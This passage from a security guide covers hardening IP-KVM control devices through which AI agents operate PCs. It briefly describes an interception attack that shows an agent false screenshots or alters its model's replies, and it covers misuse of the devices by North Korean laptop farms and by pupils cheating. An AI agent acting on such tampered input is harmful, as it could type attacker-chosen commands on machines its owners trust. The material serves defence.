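The real rise was probably smaller. runZero's *Out-of-Band, Part 1* counted 1,002 devices on 23 June 2025: 697 PiKVM, 151 NanoKVM, 73 TinyPilot, 35 JetKVM, 30 BliKVM and 16 Comet. It doesn't give a total of 404 for any combination of these products, so Eclypsium's starting figure of 404 may cover a different selection. HD Moore, runZero's founder, scanned the internet again in March 2026 and found over 1,300, according to Briefly's *Researchers disclose vulnerabilities in IP KVMs from four manufacturers*. That is about 30% more than runZero's own count nine months earlier.

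These counts cover devices whose web page is visible from the internet. Most of them presumably ask for a password, but some don't. runZero found that TinyPilot's free version had no login feature, and says that in 2024 a US Defense Department workstation was open to anyone through a TinyPilot with its default settings. JetKVM owners can choose to have no password.

Whoever first opens the setup page of a new or reset JetKVM or Comet sets its password, so the owner should finish setup before connecting the device to a target. A second-hand Comet also needs the new firmware, because GL.iNet's notice includes a fifth flaw, found by Dustin Eastman, that left a reset device linked to the previous user's account.

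An IP-KVM's flaws can be dangerous even when the device is kept off the internet. Asadoorian points out that attackers often get into a company's network first, for example through an infected PC, and then look for something useful. An IP-KVM with no password would be very useful to them.

### The link between the agent and the control device

Liang's OpenCode setup for the NanoKVM-Go turns off certificate checking. The connection is still encrypted, but OpenCode will accept any device that answers at the NanoKVM's address without verifying that it is the NanoKVM.

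An attacker who can intercept traffic on that network could therefore pose as the NanoKVM, collect the API key that OpenCode sends in its requests, and use it to operate the target. They could also show the agent false screenshots and read any password it types.

The setting turns off checking for the whole OpenCode process, so it presumably affects the connection to the model provider as well as the one to the NanoKVM. Someone intercepting the provider connection could then read the screenshots sent to the model, or change the model's replies so that the agent types something else.

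Liang's restriction to a trusted local network is reasonable for a test at home. But an office network with visitors' phones and a few old printers isn't trusted in this sense, and people can easily forget to turn off a setting they enabled to make the agent work.

It's better to give the control device a certificate that the agent's computer accepts. Ullrich (2026) recommends this in *Risks of OOB Access via IP KVM Devices*, even for connections through a VPN (an encrypted tunnel into a private network), and installed a certificate on a PiKVM without much trouble. OpenCode's setting suggests that it is built on Node.js, and Node.js programs can often accept an extra certificate through `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` without turning off certificate checking. If that fails, another option, which Liang mentions, is to put a separate program in front of the NanoKVM to handle certificates, though this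 is too complicated for most users. The remaining option is to put the agent's computer and the control device on a network with no other devices.

### Control devices that nobody approved

An intruder can also use their own IP-KVM. According to Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet*, North Korea has placed thousands of remote IT workers in foreign companies under false identities to raise money for its government. Once hired, such a worker has the company laptop sent to an accomplice in the country where the job is. The accomplice keeps it running, often alongside other laptops in a "laptop farm". The worker then operates it from abroad through remote-access software or an IP-KVM such as PiKVM or TinyPilot. Microsoft cites a US government finding that over 300 US companies unknowingly employed these workers between 2020 and 2022.

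Microsoft's *Imposter for hire* describes a case in which investigators found four user accounts connecting PiKVM devices to employer-issued workstations. Outsiders used the devices to take data from the company's network. Microsoft disabled the accounts, restored the machines from clean backups and traced the activity to the North Korean scheme.

In Microsoft's accounts, people were at the other end of the IP-KVM, but an AI agent's connection would look the same. Safeguards on the laptop would hardly have helped, because the worker could sign in with a valid account. The employer's network scans couldn't find the IP-KVM because it was on the accomplice's network, and the laptop's location looked right.

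That leaves the employer with checks on the person and on what is plugged into the laptop. Microsoft recommends verifying identity on camera during hiring, and watching for staff who are never seen on video or who share an internet address with a known laptop farm. According to runZero, most IP-KVMs can be identified by their default settings. Their USB devices have standard names, and the monitor they emulate is often an unusually old model. Windows logs both kinds of device when someone connects them. Users can avoid this check by changing the defaults, so it mainly catches careless people. *Detecting IP KVMs* (Ullrich, 2026) mentions that it might also catch employees who leave an IP-KVM on their office PC so that they can work from home unnoticed.

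Bigham's main worry about HIDAgent is a smaller kind of misuse, in which pupils plug it into locked-down school laptops to have a model do their work. Bigham notes that the agent would still need a password, but the pupil knows it and can also approve a new keyboard on a Mac. In Bigham's trials, the keyboard dialogs in macOS and Windows could be dismissed or ignored, so someone has to check what is plugged in during an exam.

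### Protecting the control device

The control device should be on its own management network, which administrators reach through a VPN. Firewall rules can then allow connections to it only from the administrators' computers and the one that runs the agent's program. If the model runs in the cloud, the agent's computer needs internet access, but the control device usually needs it only to fetch updates. Blocking the device's other outgoing connections makes it harder for an intruder to control the device from outside. Eclypsium also suggests watching for connections to unknown addresses.

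People should log in with a long, unique password, plus a second factor where the device offers one. PiKVM supports one-time codes, according to Ullrich, and Garcia thought that only GL.iNet's device, of the four tested, had a second factor. The web page and the underlying Linux system may have separate passwords. runZero found that changing the web password on an earlier NanoKVM version did not change the Linux one.

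Two-factor authentication adds little protection for an agent that logs in unattended, because the secret for one-time codes would sit on the same computer as the password or API key. The firewall rule matters more here, because it stops a stolen key from working on any other machine. Liang also advises turning MCP off when nobody needs it, which stops a stolen key from working between jobs.

For a PC that needs repair twice a year, an administrator can go further and turn off the network switch port that the control device uses. The device stays plugged in, but nobody can reach it over the network until somebody turns the port on again. The switch must not depend on the PC being repaired.

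The control device should be updated only when no job is running, because if it restarts during an installation, the agent loses its view of the target's screen. An update can also turn off the programming interface, so it's worth updating one device first and repeating the bench check on it before updating the rest.

An inventory should record each control device's model, firmware version and target. Someone then has to compare it with a network scan to find unrecorded devices. There may be few of them. In the networks runZero sampled in 2025, most new IP-KVMs were single devices in home labs, and only PiKVM and JetKVM turned up in networks with more than 2,000 devices. Older data-centre models were about ten times as common as those two together. Low-cost models have become more popular since then, so a company should still run the scan.

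Ullrich recommends sending login records to a central server and getting a message at every login. If an agent logs in forty times a day, those messages would be too frequent to be useful. A program can instead compare logins with the job schedule and report only those that match no scheduled job.

Many control devices can move the mouse slightly to keep the target's screen awake, and runZero warns that anyone who takes over such a device gets an unlocked desktop. The owner should turn this feature off so that the screen locks as usual, and the agent should lock the screen at the end of each job.

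Eclypsium warns that an intruder who breaks into a control device can hide tools on it and reinfect the target after a clean-up. The owner should therefore unplug the control device before reinstalling the target, and replace the device if there's no reliable way to rewrite its software. The intruder could also have recorded everything that passed through the device, so the owner needs to change every password, PIN and recovery key typed through it.

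### Protecting the target

The safeguards on the target matter when somebody else controls its keyboard and screen. Each of them also gets in the way of some legitimate work:

| Threat | Safeguard | What it leaves open | Repairs it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger reaches the control device | Separate management network with a VPN | An infected computer that is allowed on that network | Any, while the VPN or that network is down |
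| Someone guesses or steals a login | Long password, second factor, firewall rule for the agent's key | Use of the key from the agent's own computer | Emergency access from a computer not on the list |
| A published flaw in the control device | Prompt updates | Flaws that nobody has reported or the maker won't fix | Any, during the update |
| An unapproved control device | Inventory, and a policy that accepts only listed USB devices | Firmware menus, recovery systems, and devices that imitate a listed keyboard | Work in the operating system with an emergency IP-KVM or a replacement keyboard |
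| Changed firmware settings | Firmware password | Someone at the machine, since many desktop boards have a way to clear it | Every change in setup, until somebody supplies the password |
| A system started from the intruder's disk image | No starting from USB, disc or network | Recovery tools on the PC's own disk | Reinstallation or rescue from virtual media |
| Altered boot software | Secure Boot | Any signed system, including ordinary Linux installers | Unsigned rescue tools, and some older installers |
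| Reading the disk | Disk encryption with a start-up PIN | A PC that is already running, or a PIN typed through a hacked device | Unattended restarts, and rescue work without the recovery key |
| An employee who hands over access | Identity checks, and a log of new USB devices and monitors | A device with changed names | None, but docking stations cause false alarms |

The firmware password has to come first, because without it anyone who can open the setup menu can turn USB booting back on and turn Secure Boot off. It should also cover the one-time boot menu, which is a separate setting on some PCs. A person should choose the password, enter it at the machine, and store it in the same place as the BitLocker recovery key. On servers, the BMC can often choose the boot device, so it needs the same protection as an IP-KVM.

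Secure Boot does not stop an intruder with virtual media from starting an ordinary signed Linux image and copying or erasing an unencrypted disk. Encryption protects the files from copying, but the intruder can still erase the disk. Of the measures in the table, only the block on external starts, backed by the firmware password, makes that much harder.

If BitLocker has no start-up PIN, an intruder can restart the PC and reach the Windows sign-in screen. A PIN stops them before Windows starts, and the TPM limits the number of wrong guesses. The PIN also stops the agent, so after an overnight crash the PC waits at the prompt until somebody types it.

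An administrator can suspend BitLocker before a planned restart, as before a firmware change. Companies can also use Network Unlock, a Windows feature that starts a PC without the PIN while it is connected by cable to the company's network. The PIN is probably more trouble than it's worth on a desktop PC in a locked office or a server that has to restart unattended, but it is worth using on a laptop that travels with customer data.

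USB policies have a similar limit because they apply only once the operating system starts. Windows administrators can allow only listed devices, and USBGuard does the same on Linux, but the firmware menus will still accept any keyboard. If an agent may have to repair these PCs one day, its control device should be on the list before the policy takes effect. Otherwise the device will work in the setup menu and stop responding once Windows starts, which looks like a driver fault.

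#### Unlocking a PC for one repair

Take a branch-office PC with a firmware password, Secure Boot, encryption and no external starts, and suppose that Windows no longer loads. An agent can still use the recovery environment on the disk, type the recovery key and repair the boot files. If that environment is damaged too, the agent needs a rescue image, and somebody has to unlock the PC for it:

1. A person approves the unlocking for this PC and this job.
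2. The controlling program types the firmware password, so that the model never receives it, and the agent allows starting from USB. It leaves Secure Boot on if the image is signed, which avoids one likely cause of a BitLocker recovery prompt.
3. The agent starts the rescue image once, makes the repair and ejects the image.
4. The agent turns USB starting off again, saves, and restarts twice without pressing any keys.
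5. The program attaches a harmless bootable image and tries to start from it. The firmware should refuse.

People often skip the last step, and nothing in daily use shows that a PC was left unlocked. It's also worth practising the whole procedure on one PC of each model before locking the others. The password may not work through the emulated keyboard, perhaps because the firmware expects another layout, and it's much better to discover this on a bench than when Windows has failed on a PC in another city.
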